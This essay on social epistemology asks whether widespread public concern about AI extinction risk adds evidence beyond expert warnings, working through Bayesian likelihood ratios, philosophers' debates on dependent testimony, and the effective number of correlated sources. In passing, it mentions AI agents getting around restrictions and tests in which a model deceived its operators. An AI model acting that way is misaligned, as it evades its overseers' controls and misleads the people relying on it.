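# When Growing Public Concern About AI Counts as Independent Confirmation of Expert Worry

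## The argument from spreading concern

Many of the people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think advanced systems carry a serious chance of catastrophe, a judgement referred to here as "expert worry". Its best-known expression is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures signed in May 2023. The one-sentence statement calls the prevention of AI-caused extinction "a global priority" and puts it on a level with preventing nuclear war and pandemics. The concern has since spread well beyond the people who first voiced it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

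A reader who has already heard the experts may wonder whether this wider concern is a further reason to believe them. It is if it counts as confirmation, meaning evidence that should raise one's probability for a claim beyond what the evidence already counted supports. Here the claim is that advanced AI carries a serious chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, which this report calls the risk claim. Whether public concern confirms the risk claim is a narrower question than whether the claim is true, and people who disagree about the risk claim can work on it together.

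Campaigners linked expert and public opinion from the start. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wrote that the signatories' sentence "affirms growing public sentiment" and cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. There the experts vouch for the public. Turned round, so that the public vouches for the experts, the argument goes like this:

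1. AI experts warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Concern about such a catastrophe then spreads to people outside the experts' circle.
3. Those people judged the matter for themselves.
4. So their concern confirms the experts' warning.

The warnings and polls are on record, so nobody needs to dispute premises 1 and 2. The argument depends on premise 3. Suppose premise 3 is false in the most extreme way: every concerned person outside the field read the same headline about the same expert and believed it. Premises 1 and 2 would still be true, and the polls would measure how widely the headline had spread.

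The most famous instance of this form of reasoning is the common consent argument, which treats widespread belief in God as evidence that God exists and goes back at least to Plato's *Laws*. Most philosophers now ignore that argument, but Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, thinks the general idea should be taken more seriously, because people routinely and rightly treat one another's beliefs as evidence. Someone who expects the recycling truck tomorrow, and then sees every neighbour's bin at the kerb this morning, should change their mind. Kelly's condition is that the truth of a belief must be part of the best explanation of why so many people hold it. The neighbours' belief normally meets this condition, since the likeliest reason for a full row of bins is that several people know the schedule, though the street would look the same if everyone had copied the first bin. Premise 3 is in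 effect the claim that public concern about AI meets the condition too.

Philosophers separately debate when a person may believe what someone else tells them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces this debate to David Hume, who based trust in speakers on experience of their reliability, and Thomas Reid, who thought people properly trust others before they have any such experience. Reid's view does not establish premise 3, because a reader may be entitled to trust a neighbour who calls AI dangerous and still learn nothing new if the neighbour is repeating an expert the reader has already heard.

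### How much a piece of evidence should move belief

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how confident someone is in a claim. Odds carry the same information in another form: the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A racehorse with 7-to-5 odds of winning, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), has a 7/12 chance of winning and a 5/12 chance of losing. Bayes' rule, after the British cleric Thomas Bayes, fixes how the odds should change when evidence comes in:

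new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a positive result on a medical test, this is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, so a test that flags 90 percent of sick patients and 30 percent of healthy ones has a ratio of 3. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Even evidence that fits a claim perfectly does not support it if the evidence would be just as likely were the claim false.

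In an example with figures invented for easy arithmetic, a reader starts with 10 percent confidence in the risk claim, which is that the chance of catastrophe is serious. This confidence differs from "p(doom)", researchers' slang for the probability of the catastrophe itself. The reader's odds are 1 to 9. If the experts' current level of worry is three times as likely when the risk claim is true as when it is false, taking that worry into account raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent confidence.

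Now the public grows concerned as well. Write E for expert worry and C for public concern. The reader has already counted E, so the ratio for C must take E as given. Public concern adds to expert worry only if

P(C | E, claim true) > P(C | E, claim false)

where the upright bar stands for "given". In words: once the experts have warned, the public must be more likely to become concerned if the danger is real than if it is not.

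Suppose the probability that public concern would spread is 0.8 if the experts are right and 0.2 if they are wrong. The ratio is 4, so the reader's odds that the experts are right go from 1 to 3 up to 4 to 3, and confidence rises from 25 percent to about 57 percent. But a dramatic warning from famous scientists might have spread almost as readily if it had been mistaken. If the second probability is 0.7, the ratio falls to about 1.14 and confidence rises only to about 28 percent. The public is equally concerned in both cases. The gap of nearly thirty points comes entirely from the probability that concern would have spread if the experts were wrong, which polls don't measure.

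One way to get a grip on the missing number is to imagine that the public had shrugged. The rule works in both directions, as the last column here shows for a reader who starts from 25 percent:

| P(C \| E, true) | P(C \| E, false) | Likelihood ratio | Confidence if concern spreads | Confidence if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 57% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 28% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
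| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 23% | 33% |

Anyone who raises their estimate to 57 percent on hearing of public concern must have been ready to lower it to 8 percent on hearing of public indifference. Probably few people who cite polls in support of the risk claim would have lowered their estimate that far. Those who would not have done so do not really believe the ratio is 4.

It is easy to overlook the condition "given E" and so count the experts' evidence twice. Suppose experts worry with probability 0.9 if the risk claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, a ratio of 3. Suppose also that the public only follows the experts, becoming concerned with probability 0.8 when they worry and 0.1 when they do not, whether or not the claim is true. Public concern then has a probability of 0.73 if the claim is true and 0.31 if it is false, a ratio of about 2.4. Someone who did not know what the experts thought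 could use that ratio, because public concern would be indirect evidence of expert worry. But for someone who started at 10 percent and has already moved to 25 percent because experts worry, public concern adds no further evidence. Multiplying the two ratios would wrongly raise that person's estimate to about 44 percent.

### Three routes to concern

"Judged for themselves" in premise 3 is vague, and people come to be concerned about AI in ways that deserve very different weights.

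Some concerned people have evidence of their own. A programmer who watches an AI agent get around a restriction, and becomes uneasy about more capable successors, has a private signal, which is information that one person has and others lack. Concern of this kind can push the ratio well above 1, provided the signal is more likely in a world where the danger is real and bears on the specific danger in question. Axios noted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that much of the public's dislike of AI began with worries about employment, electricity costs and the building of data centers, well before most Americans had heard talk of extinction. A family's knowledge of its own electricity bill is also private information, but it isn't evidence about whether humans could lose control of AI.

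Some people examine the same evidence as the experts. A lawyer or a physicist can read published tests in which a model deceived its operators and reach the experts' conclusion without deferring to anybody. Their agreement adds no new facts, but it does provide a second reading of the existing ones. John Stuart Mill thought this was worth little and that other people's opinions should only prompt a thinker to weigh the reasons behind them. Kelly replies that thinkers make mistakes, so how others responded to the same reasons is itself information, just as someone who has done a long calculation should gain confidence when others reach the same total. This support is limited, however. In another example, Kelly imagines framing a butler so skilfully that the whole public reasonably believes the butler is guilty. Their agreement shows only that they read the planted clues as anyone would. Likewise,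 if the published tests of AI systems were misleading, even a large number of careful readers would reach the same wrong conclusion.

Public concern can also grow when people relay a warning. Axios reported that a researcher's resignation post about AI risk drew over 110 million views in September 2026. Many readers had only the author's word to rely on. A person who would have believed the post whether or not it was right contributes a likelihood ratio of 1. Diffusion is this spread of a claim from its first advocates to others who add no evidence of their own.

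In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) diagram such differences with arrows from causes to opinions. A private cause affects only one opinion, while a common cause affects several. A common cause may be evidence, such as fingerprints in a trial, or something irrelevant, such as sunny weather that puts every juror in a forgiving mood. They also consider people who follow an "opinion leader", in which case the majority's judgment is no better than the leader's.

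The diagrams clarify what independence has to mean. Two competent jurors will tend to agree simply because the defendant's guilt or innocence influences both, and that correlation makes their agreement informative. Their opinions need only be conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one opinion doesn't help us predict the other. Sunny weather violates this condition if it makes jurors more lenient. Even given the facts of the crime, one juror's lenient verdict is then evidence of sunny weather, and so evidence that the next juror will be lenient too. For AI, a general distrust of technology companies might have the same effect by making both experts and the public readier to expect the worst.

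### Dependence is not disproof

Even if nearly all public concern about AI is relayed, it does not follow that the danger is hype. Kelly describes ten people with a mathematical problem. Nine of them answer 138, but only one of the nine did the calculation, and the other eight copied the answer, directly or at second hand. In that case, he writes, "the numbers drop out". The answer deserves the same credence it would have if only the person who calculated it had given it, so the copying is no reason to think that 138 is wrong.

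The same holds for the reader in the worked example. A reader who had raised their estimate to 57 percent, and then learns that the public would have been equally concerned had the experts been mistaken, should lower it to 25 percent. Going lower would require a further finding, such as that false alarms of this sort spread better than true ones, as in the bottom row of the table, or that the experts' reasons are weaker than they looked.

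Suspected copying weakens the evidence from spreading concern even when nobody can show how the concern arose. Kelly points out that a plausible rival explanation of a widespread belief reduces the support the belief provides before anyone has established that explanation, and that the support returns to the extent that the explanation loses credibility. In the example, a reader who cannot decide between 0.2 and 0.7 and weights them equally should use their average of 0.45, which leads to about 37 percent and removes well over half of the apparent gain.

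### Counting the witnesses on one list

The same problem arises among the experts and leaders whom advocates cite. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a global halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that has long warned of extinction. Near the start they describe a broad consensus that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat, and they bring seven items in support:

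- a 2024 article in *Science* led by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton
- the 2023 extinction statement
- Bengio's remark that he saw a twenty percent probability of catastrophe
- a 2023 survey of AI researchers
- separate remarks by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI

Bengio appears there three times. At least four of the *Science* article's first ten authors (Bengio, Hinton, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang) also signed the statement. Amodei and Altman signed it too, although Scher and colleagues present company leaders as a separate group to which the experts' understanding "extends". Musk is the only one of the four people they quote whom the Center for AI Safety did not name as a notable signatory.

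A second appearance by the same person can still be informative. The statement contains no probability, so a signatory might have had 1 percent or 50 percent in mind, and Bengio's later figure shows how high his estimate was. Signing together also doesn't prove that people copied one another. The Center for AI Safety observed that concerns about the most severe risks can be hard to voice, and it wanted the statement to show how many people shared them. People who sign for that reason coordinate when they speak, but each may have formed the view alone, years before.

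Altman's remark shows how hard it can be to judge whether even one witness is independent. In the blog post it comes from, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he calls superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thinks other threats, such as an engineered virus, are more certain to happen, but he ranks machine intelligence first because it could kill everyone. He also recommends the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best thing he has seen on the topic, so part of his worry may have come from Bostrom, and any other witness whom the book persuaded would share that source. But Altman also gives reasons, including one from his own experience. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. His post and Musk's 2017 remark can't be echoes of the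 2023 statement because they came before it, though all three could derive from an older source.

Scher and colleagues do not claim that their sources are independent. The overlap matters little if the aim is to show that serious people are worried, but it misleads a reader who counts each item as separate evidence. Seven independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise someone's confidence from 10 percent to more than 99. The list can't justify that increase, and reading more lists may not help. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also includes Bengio and Hinton. It quotes Hinton in 2024 putting the existential risk above 50 percent, while Axios gives his estimate of AI-caused extinction as 10 to 20 percent. Someone who saw only the numbers could easily take them for the views of two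 different scientists.

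## When a second opinion adds nothing to the first

A reader who notices that both figures came from Hinton can easily count him only once. It is harder to decide how to count two people when one may have got the opinion from the other. Much of the recent philosophical debate about such cases starts from Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which is about how a novice should choose between specialists who disagree.

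Goldman gives two examples to cast doubt on the idea of siding with whichever view has more specialists behind it. In the first, a guru has slavish followers who believe whatever the guru believes. It would be odd if the guru's view became more credible each time another follower joined. In the second, someone hears a rumour from one person and then from three more. If all four accepted the same story uncritically, the listener learns nothing about its truth from the last three.

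The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold exactly the same beliefs. If the guru is right 90 percent of the time, so is every follower. Goldman points out that this is a problem for an earlier model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, in which a novice gives some weight to anyone whose opinion is better than a random guess. Each follower would then move the novice a little further towards the guru's view. So something besides reliability has to determine which opinions count.

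### Goldman's test for an extra believer

Suppose that X and Y both believe a claim. Goldman's test comes from splitting the likelihood ratio for their two beliefs into a product of two fractions. One is what X's belief is worth alone:

P(X believes | claim true) / P(X believes | claim false)

The other is what Y's belief adds to it:

P(Y believes | X believes, claim true) / P(Y believes | X believes, claim false)

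If Y follows X blindly, Y is certain to believe whatever X believes, whether or not it is true. Both probabilities in Y's fraction are then 1, so the fraction is 1 and multiplying by it changes nothing.

Y's agreement can add nothing even if Y follows X only some of the time. Whether Y adopts 80 percent of X's opinions or 40 percent, Y's fraction is still 1 as long as the percentage is the same for X's mistakes as for X's correct beliefs. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". An example would be an editor who prints 40 percent of an institute's press releases, choosing them by how much space is left on the page. Y adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. This is the inequality that public concern had to satisfy in the previous section, with the experts as X and the public as Y.

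Expert worry has moved the reader from 10 percent to 25 percent. If a listener accepts 80 percent of sound warnings and 40 percent of mistaken ones, the fraction for that listener's concern is 80/40, or 2, and the reader should move from 25 percent to 40 percent.

Goldman describes two ways Y could become this discriminating. Y might reach the belief without relying on X at all, as when two people witness the same event separately or run separate experiments. Or Y might hear X's reasons, think of objections that never occurred to X, and agree only after finding answers to them. Either way, Y had a chance of avoiding any mistake X made.

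A novice often can't tell how a second expert came to agree with the first. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may assume that one expert's opinion is independent of another's, given the truth of the matter, and so may count the experts on each side. Goldman rejects this assumption. He says that even when neither of two experts has influenced the other, a third has very often influenced both. He allows that a novice might reasonably presume some independence among scientists, because they can be expected to criticise one another. But he would not tell a novice to side with creationists if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, since he thinks creationists depend more on their opinion leaders. A small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

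### Followers who are good judges of experts

In *When experts disagree* (2007), the philosopher David Coady rejects, as a general rule, the principle behind the guru example, which is that a novice who knows several opinions to be totally non-independent should be moved by only one of them. He thinks Goldman's formal argument for the principle assumes without justification that the probability of the claim stays fixed when the novice learns that a follower agrees. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate, explain the objection with a meteorologist whose followers believe the forecast only because the meteorologist made it. The followers may know how earlier forecasts turned out, so they can be good judges of meteorologists even if they are bad at meteorology. If they are, their trust is a reason for a newcomer to believe the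 forecast.

Suppose a newcomer to a town thinks that rain is as likely as not, and that the local forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or useless (right half the time). A forecast of rain should make the newcomer 70 percent confident of rain. Then a long-time resident, who hasn't looked at the sky, picks up an umbrella because of the forecast. If the resident relies on good forecasters 80 percent of the time and on useless ones 40 percent of the time, the newcomer's confidence should rise to about 77 percent.

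Coady is right that the resident's agreement counts as evidence, even though the resident is a follower. But the resident also passes Goldman's test. From the newcomer's point of view, the resident has about a 66 percent chance of following a correct forecast of rain and a 47 percent chance of following a mistaken one, because correct forecasts come more often from good forecasters. So the example refutes the claim that followers never add anything, but it doesn't refute Goldman's inequality.

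This kind of support disappears once the newcomer knows the forecaster well. Someone already sure that the forecaster was good would have been 90 percent confident of rain on hearing the forecast, and the umbrella would add nothing. Most readers who know Hinton's name already know that he is an eminent computer scientist, so they learn very little about his competence from a stranger's trust in him. They would learn more from the trust of a colleague who had watched his predictions succeed or fail for decades.

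### Rumours that survive their hearers

Coady (2006) defends Goldman's other example, rumours, at greater length in *Rumour Has It*, and concludes that they are an important source of justified belief and knowledge. In his sense, a rumour is a story that has passed through quite a large number of people, any of whom could have declined to repeat it. He thinks a rumour is more likely to survive if the people who spread it are reliable, so hearing one is evidence that many reliable people found it plausible.

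Even if each person who hears a story is only slightly more likely to repeat it when it is true, the effect can become large over many retellings. Suppose each hearer passes on 90 percent of true stories and 80 percent of false ones. A story that survives ten such hearers has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 in favor of its being true. If the hearers pass on 90 percent of both kinds, the ratio stays at 1 however many people repeat the story. If people repeat false stories more readily because they are more exciting, survival is evidence against the story. The ratio of 3.2 also depends on the ten hearers checking the story separately. If they all lack the same crucial fact, they will all miss the same errors.

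The philosopher C.A.J. Coady, who takes the opposite view of rumour from David Coady, observes that a rumour can begin as pure speculation, and that the people repeating it often know they have no competence in the matter and may embellish it. Dentith (2013), in *Have You Heard?*, sides mostly with David Coady and describes passing on rumours as a kind of fact-checking. In Dentith's example, Ewan has heard that his boss, Cindy, spent much of a party alone with a colleague, and he tries the story out on Amanda. If Amanda knows that Cindy was seeing someone else at the time, Ewan should give the story up. Dentith also recalls that an accurate rumour about the announcement of Osama bin Laden's death spread on Twitter almost an hour before the official press conference.

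On Dentith's account, hearers check whether a story fits their other beliefs. This helps somewhat in an office, where Amanda knows whom Cindy was seeing, but it helps less in a community whose members share a false belief, because stories that agree with that belief will pass the check. Dentith accepts that conspiracy theories can spread quickly in such communities, and that people sometimes make up rumours to suit their audience.

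The survival of a rumour is good evidence that it is true only if many of the people who hear it know something that would expose a false version. Many people could check a rumour that a certain chatbot invents legal citations, but very few could catch a mistake in the claim that advanced AI might escape human control. That millions of people have repeated the claim about escape is therefore much weaker evidence that it is true.

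### Lackey's case for counting dependent opinions

Philosophers on both sides of the debate about disagreement support the idea that dependent opinions add nothing. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) quotes two of them. Adam Elga, who thinks people should usually move towards those who disagree with them, calls the idea "completely uncontroversial". Kelly, who often defends standing firm, writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". The paper is about a 2013 argument by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey that both are wrong.

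Lackey distinguishes two ways a belief can rest entirely on someone else's word. When people's reliance on a source is autonomous, they assess whether it is reliable, watch for signs that it has gone wrong, and compare what they hear with what they already know. Those who rely on it non-autonomously just parrot it, much as a very young child accepts everything its parents say. In an example from Alves and Posselt, two food analysts, Catarina and Daniel, disagree about whether a pizza contained gluten. Abigail, a third analyst, missed the test and agrees with Catarina purely on Catarina's word. But Abigail has good evidence that Catarina is a capable analyst, would have balked at a result that clashed with her own knowledge of the field, and takes responsibility for the claim when she repeats it. Lackey would say that Abigail's reliance is autonomous, so Daniel faces two opponents.

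Lackey agrees that Abigail adds nothing if she merely parrots Catarina, but gives a different reason. Someone who would believe Catarina whatever she said is not forming beliefs rationally, and so is not the equal of the other two analysts. We can discount Abigail's opinion on that ground, without any principle about dependence. If Lackey is right, an opinion that rests wholly on another's either deserves some weight or is worthless for a reason other than its dependence.

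### Whether the agreement was predictable

Barnett replies with an example about a logic exam. A student who is stuck cheats by looking at three neighbours' papers. Anna has answered "not-p", while Beth and Chad have both answered "p". All three are about equally good at logic, so the student should write "p". But if the student saw Chad copy Beth's answer, there is no more reason to write "p" than "not-p".

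Whether Chad, who blindly copies Beth's answers, counts as her equal depends on how we measure equality. Lackey judges it by how rational people are, so Chad falls short. Elga judges it by how accurate they are, so Chad does as well as Beth because he gives the same answers. Anyone who uses Elga's measure still needs a principle about dependence to explain why Chad's answer adds nothing to Beth's.

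Barnett's next example is meant to work on either measure. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, while millions of other people go by its strut. Each method is right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. When a chicken walks past, Dawn judges it to be female and the millions judge it to be male. An onlooker who knows all this should think the two answers equally likely, because one of the methods has failed on this chicken and they are equally reliable.

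Dawn and the others have different evidence, which might matter, so Barnett also considers the case without her. If one person who goes by the strut says "male", the onlooker should be 90 percent confident, and that shouldn't change if millions of people who use the same method agree. The extra opinions add nothing, even though these people are rational, have copied nobody, and may each have discovered the method alone.

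Barnett argues that the agreement adds nothing because anyone who knew the set-up could have foreseen it. He therefore defines Chad's belief as completely dependent on Beth's if it is rational to be certain, in advance, that Chad would arrive at his belief given that Beth arrived at hers. The two beliefs together then provide exactly as much evidence as Beth's alone. "In advance" means setting aside what Chad actually concluded, since otherwise every known opinion would count as predictable. Whether a belief counts as dependent also varies with what a person knows, so one onlooker may learn something from Chad's answer while another, who knows more about Chad, learns nothing.

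With this definition, Barnett can accept most of Lackey's verdicts. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer and then checks it. If he is known never to change an answer he has copied, his agreement adds nothing. If he sometimes finds a mistake and corrects it, nobody could have been certain that he would agree with Beth, so his agreement supports her answer.

In the harder case, Chad considers whether Beth is good at logic, decides that she is, and copies her answer without checking it. If an onlooker doesn't know what Chad decided about Beth, the matching answers are a sign that he approved of her, which is a reason to trust her. If the onlooker already knows that he approved, the match is predictable and adds nothing. Chad's approval is still a reason to trust Beth, but it would be just as good a reason if he had fallen ill and missed the exam. The same reasoning applies to Coady's meteorologist.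 The followers' good opinion of the forecaster is evidence, and their belief that it will rain is only a sign of that opinion.

An opinion can add nothing to another even if it doesn't depend on it completely. Suppose Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless it lands on six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not. But to someone who has seen Beth's answer, his shows only how the die landed. He is one of Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors. As Barnett notes, Beth's answer is still useful to someone who has seen only Chad's, just as an original can be useful to someone who has a photocopy.

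An opinion can also depend completely on a group. If Dawn asks three friends who work separately and adopts the majority's answer, she may well be more reliable than any of them, but her answer adds nothing for someone who has seen all three of theirs. Similarly, a columnist who adopts the majority view from a survey of AI researchers gives no additional evidence to readers who know the survey.

### What independent agreement is worth

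Beth and Chad will often agree simply because they are both good at logic, like the competent jurors in the previous section. Barnett's definition of complete independence allows for this and has two parts:

1. Supposing the claim is true, learning that Beth believes it does not change the probability that Chad will.
2. Supposing the claim is false, learning that Beth believes it does not change the probability that Chad will.

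This is conditional independence again. Beth's and Chad's answers can violate it even if neither copies the other. If their teacher explains some topics well and others confusingly, the whole class will tend to get the same questions right.

Barnett calculates how much agreement should raise confidence when a question has two possible answers and an onlooker has no view of their own. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times in six. Beth's answer alone should make the onlooker 83 percent confident. If Chad answers independently, the chance that both are right is 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36, and the chance that both are wrong is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. When they agree, they are therefore 25 times as likely to be right as wrong, so the onlooker should be 25/26 confident, or about 96 percent. The table compares this with the kinds of copying described above. Its 91 percent figure assumes that Chad finds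 half of Beth's mistakes, the share Barnett uses, and never changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

| How Chad answers | Chance of agreeing if Beth is right | Chance of agreeing if Beth is wrong | Onlooker's confidence once they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies blindly | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| Copies unless the die lands on six | 5/6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| Copies, then corrects half of Beth's mistakes | 1 | 1/2 | 91% |
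| Works alone | 5/6 | 1/6 | 96% |

The third row is probably the most useful for thinking about public concern. In it, Chad contributes no answer of his own and agrees with Beth whenever she is right. His agreement still adds more than half as much as it would if he were fully independent, only because he would have caught some of her errors. Partly dependent opinions like his are common, and the next section covers how much they add.

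Barnett adds that the same person can depend on someone else for some opinions and form others independently. Chad might copy Beth's answer only when she has noted that she is very sure of it, and work through the other questions himself. Similarly, a programmer might have first-hand evidence that AI agents get around restrictions, but repeat what a podcast said about extinction.

### Should experts ignore one another?

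If independent agreement is worth more, perhaps experts should try to provide it. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020), argues that experts always have some reason to do so, even if other considerations sometimes outweigh it. He compares them to a doctor giving a second opinion. The second doctor may privately think that the first is probably right, and should think so if that colleague is trustworthy. But the patient has asked for a fresh reading of the symptoms and test results, so the second doctor sets the earlier diagnosis aside. On his view, experts can still exchange evidence and arguments as much as they like, provided that each of them weighs the arguments rather than simply taking a colleague's word.

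Dellsén supports this with a proof that compares two groups of experts, one more autonomous than the other. He assumes that each expert is as likely to accept the claim as their counterpart in the other group, and that the two groups are equally likely to agree on the claim if it is true. The less autonomous group agrees more often overall. Since it agrees no more often when the claim is true, all of its extra agreement must occur when the claim is false, so its consensus is weaker evidence for the claim.

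The proof is valid, but the assumption about agreeing on truths carries most of the weight. Consider three pairs of experts, all six of whom are right five times in six, and a claim that is as likely to be true as false:

- The first pair are independent. They both accept the claim 25 times in 36 if it is true and once in 36 if it is false, so their agreement on it should make a listener 96 percent confident.
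- The second pair tend to fall for the same falsehoods. They both accept the claim 25 times in 36 if it is true and 5 times in 36 if it is false, and their agreement is worth only 83 percent.
- The third pair tend to recognise the same truths. They both accept the claim 30 times in 36 if it is true and once in 36 if it is false, and their agreement is worth 97 percent.

The third pair are less independent than the first, but their agreement is slightly better evidence. Discussion might produce such a pair if colleagues who pool their knowledge come to see the same truths but still make their mistakes separately. Dellsén's assumption rules this pair out. He introduced it to stop one group from knowing more than the other, but the members of the third pair are individually no more accurate than those of the other pairs. He also shows that a weaker assumption would do. It lets the dependent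 group be better at agreeing on truths, as long as the factor by which it is more dependent is larger, but a group's being dependent doesn't guarantee that this condition holds either.

One plausible reason for experts to think for themselves is that those who defer leave their own knowledge unused. If only one member of a committee knows enough chemistry to see the flaw in a proposal, and that member goes along with the chair, nobody will raise the flaw. But this makes independent thinking valuable only to the extent that the experts know different things. Ten people with identical training who work through the same data separately provide little more evidence than one of them would.

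This suggests a second sense of independence, in which people bring different methods and knowledge to a question. It fits Dellsén's inspiration, the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, who was impressed by theories that gain support from "classes of facts altogether different". Barnett imagines a Beth and Chad with complementary skills, who almost never make mistakes in the same area. Their agreement can be worth even more than that of two fully independent students. When several AI researchers endorse the risk claim, it is therefore worth asking whether they reached it by different kinds of work, as well as whether they made up their own minds.

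### Listeners who could have said no

Most members of the public who worry about AI have heard a warning and found it convincing. Barnett discusses a similar case, in which Beth devises an argument that persuades Chad. He asks how likely Chad was to be persuaded if the argument was good, and how likely if it was bad. We can answer these questions using facts about Beth and Chad, but not using the fact that Chad agreed. If Beth is especially charismatic, Chad was more likely to accept a bad argument from her, so his agreement is weaker evidence that the argument is good.

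Two people read the same researcher's resignation post and are now equally alarmed. One looked up the tests the researcher cited, and has dismissed other frightening posts after checking them the same way. The other has believed every frightening post about AI for years. A pollster would record the same answer from both. The first person's alarm adds something to the researcher's warning, because that person might well have dismissed a bad warning. The second person's alarm adds nothing, even if the warning is correct.

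A sceptic's agreement is informative only if they accept sound warnings more often than mistaken ones. Someone who dismisses 95 percent of all warnings, sound or not, adds no more information when they do agree than someone who accepts every warning. But if a sceptic accepts 5 percent of sound warnings and 1 percent of mistaken ones, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 5. The ratio is only 1.5 for an easily worried listener who accepts 90 percent of sound warnings and 60 percent of mistaken ones.

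## How much partly dependent opinions are worth

Suppose that Beth and Chad, the logic students from Barnett's examples, are each right five times in six, and that Chad tosses a coin before every question. If it lands heads he copies Beth's answer, and if it lands tails he works alone. Each question has two possible answers. An onlooker who sees that their answers match, but not how the coin landed, can reason as follows:

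1. If Beth is right, Chad matches her every time he copies and five times in six when he works alone. The chance of a match is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 5/6 = 11/12.
2. If Beth is wrong, Chad matches her every time he copies and one time in six when he works alone. The chance of a match is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 7/12.
3. The chance that both are right is therefore 5/6 × 11/12 = 55/72, and the chance that both are wrong is 1/6 × 7/12 = 7/72.
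4. So out of every 62 matching answers, 55 are right, which is about 89 percent.

This is roughly midway between the 83 percent for blind copying and the 96 percent for independent work, but Chad's agreement provides only a little more than a quarter as much evidence as an independent student's would, even though he does half of his own work. His agreement has a likelihood ratio of 11/7, or about 1.57, compared with 5 for independent agreement. Likelihood ratios multiply, and it takes between three and four factors of 1.57 to make 5.

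Even a little copying makes agreement much weaker evidence. Two people who work alone seldom make the same mistake, so occasional copying adds a lot to the mistakes they share. If Chad copies one answer in ten, the chance that he repeats an error of Beth's rises from 17 to 25 percent, while the chance that he repeats a correct answer rises only from 83 to 85 percent. The ratio of the second chance to the first drops from 5 to 3.4.

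### The effective number of sources

People can share mistakes without copying each other, for example because they trained together or rely on the same data. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the general case, in which several sources estimate a quantity and their errors may be correlated. The correlation, r, is 0 if the errors have no tendency to rise and fall together and 1 if they always do so in exact proportion. Clemen and Winkler showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, called the effective number of sources. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains that they found this number by asking how many independent experts would leave a decision maker with the same remaining error.

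The derivation needs the idea of variance, which for errors that average out to zero is the average of the squared errors. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) writes the variance in a form that makes the steps short:

1. Take n sources whose errors all have variance s². Split each error into a part that every source shares, with variance r × s², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r) × s². Any two errors built like this have correlation r.
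2. Average the n estimates. The shared part survives untouched, because every source has it. The separate parts partly cancel, and their variance shrinks to (1 − r) × s²/n.
3. The average of m independent sources would have an error variance of s²/m. The two averages are equally good if 1/m = r + (1 − r)/n.
4. Solving for m gives the effective number:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In step 3, 1/m can never be smaller than r, however large n becomes. So the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

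With 100 sources and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent sources is 100/20.8, or about 4.8, and adding more sources can't raise it above 5. One large 2023 survey had responses from 2,778 AI researchers. With that many sources and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number would be 2,778/278.7, or just under 10. The first 90 alone would give 9.1.

| Number of sources | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
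|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 1.82 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 1.98 |
| 2,778 | 97 | 9.97 | 4.99 | 2.00 |
| Ceiling | 100 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

With Chad's coin, his errors and Beth's have a correlation of exactly 0.5. The pair is then worth 1.33 students by the formula, compared with about 1.28 by the likelihood ratios. The figures differ because the formula is for numerical estimates with bell-shaped errors, and Beth and Chad give yes-or-no answers.

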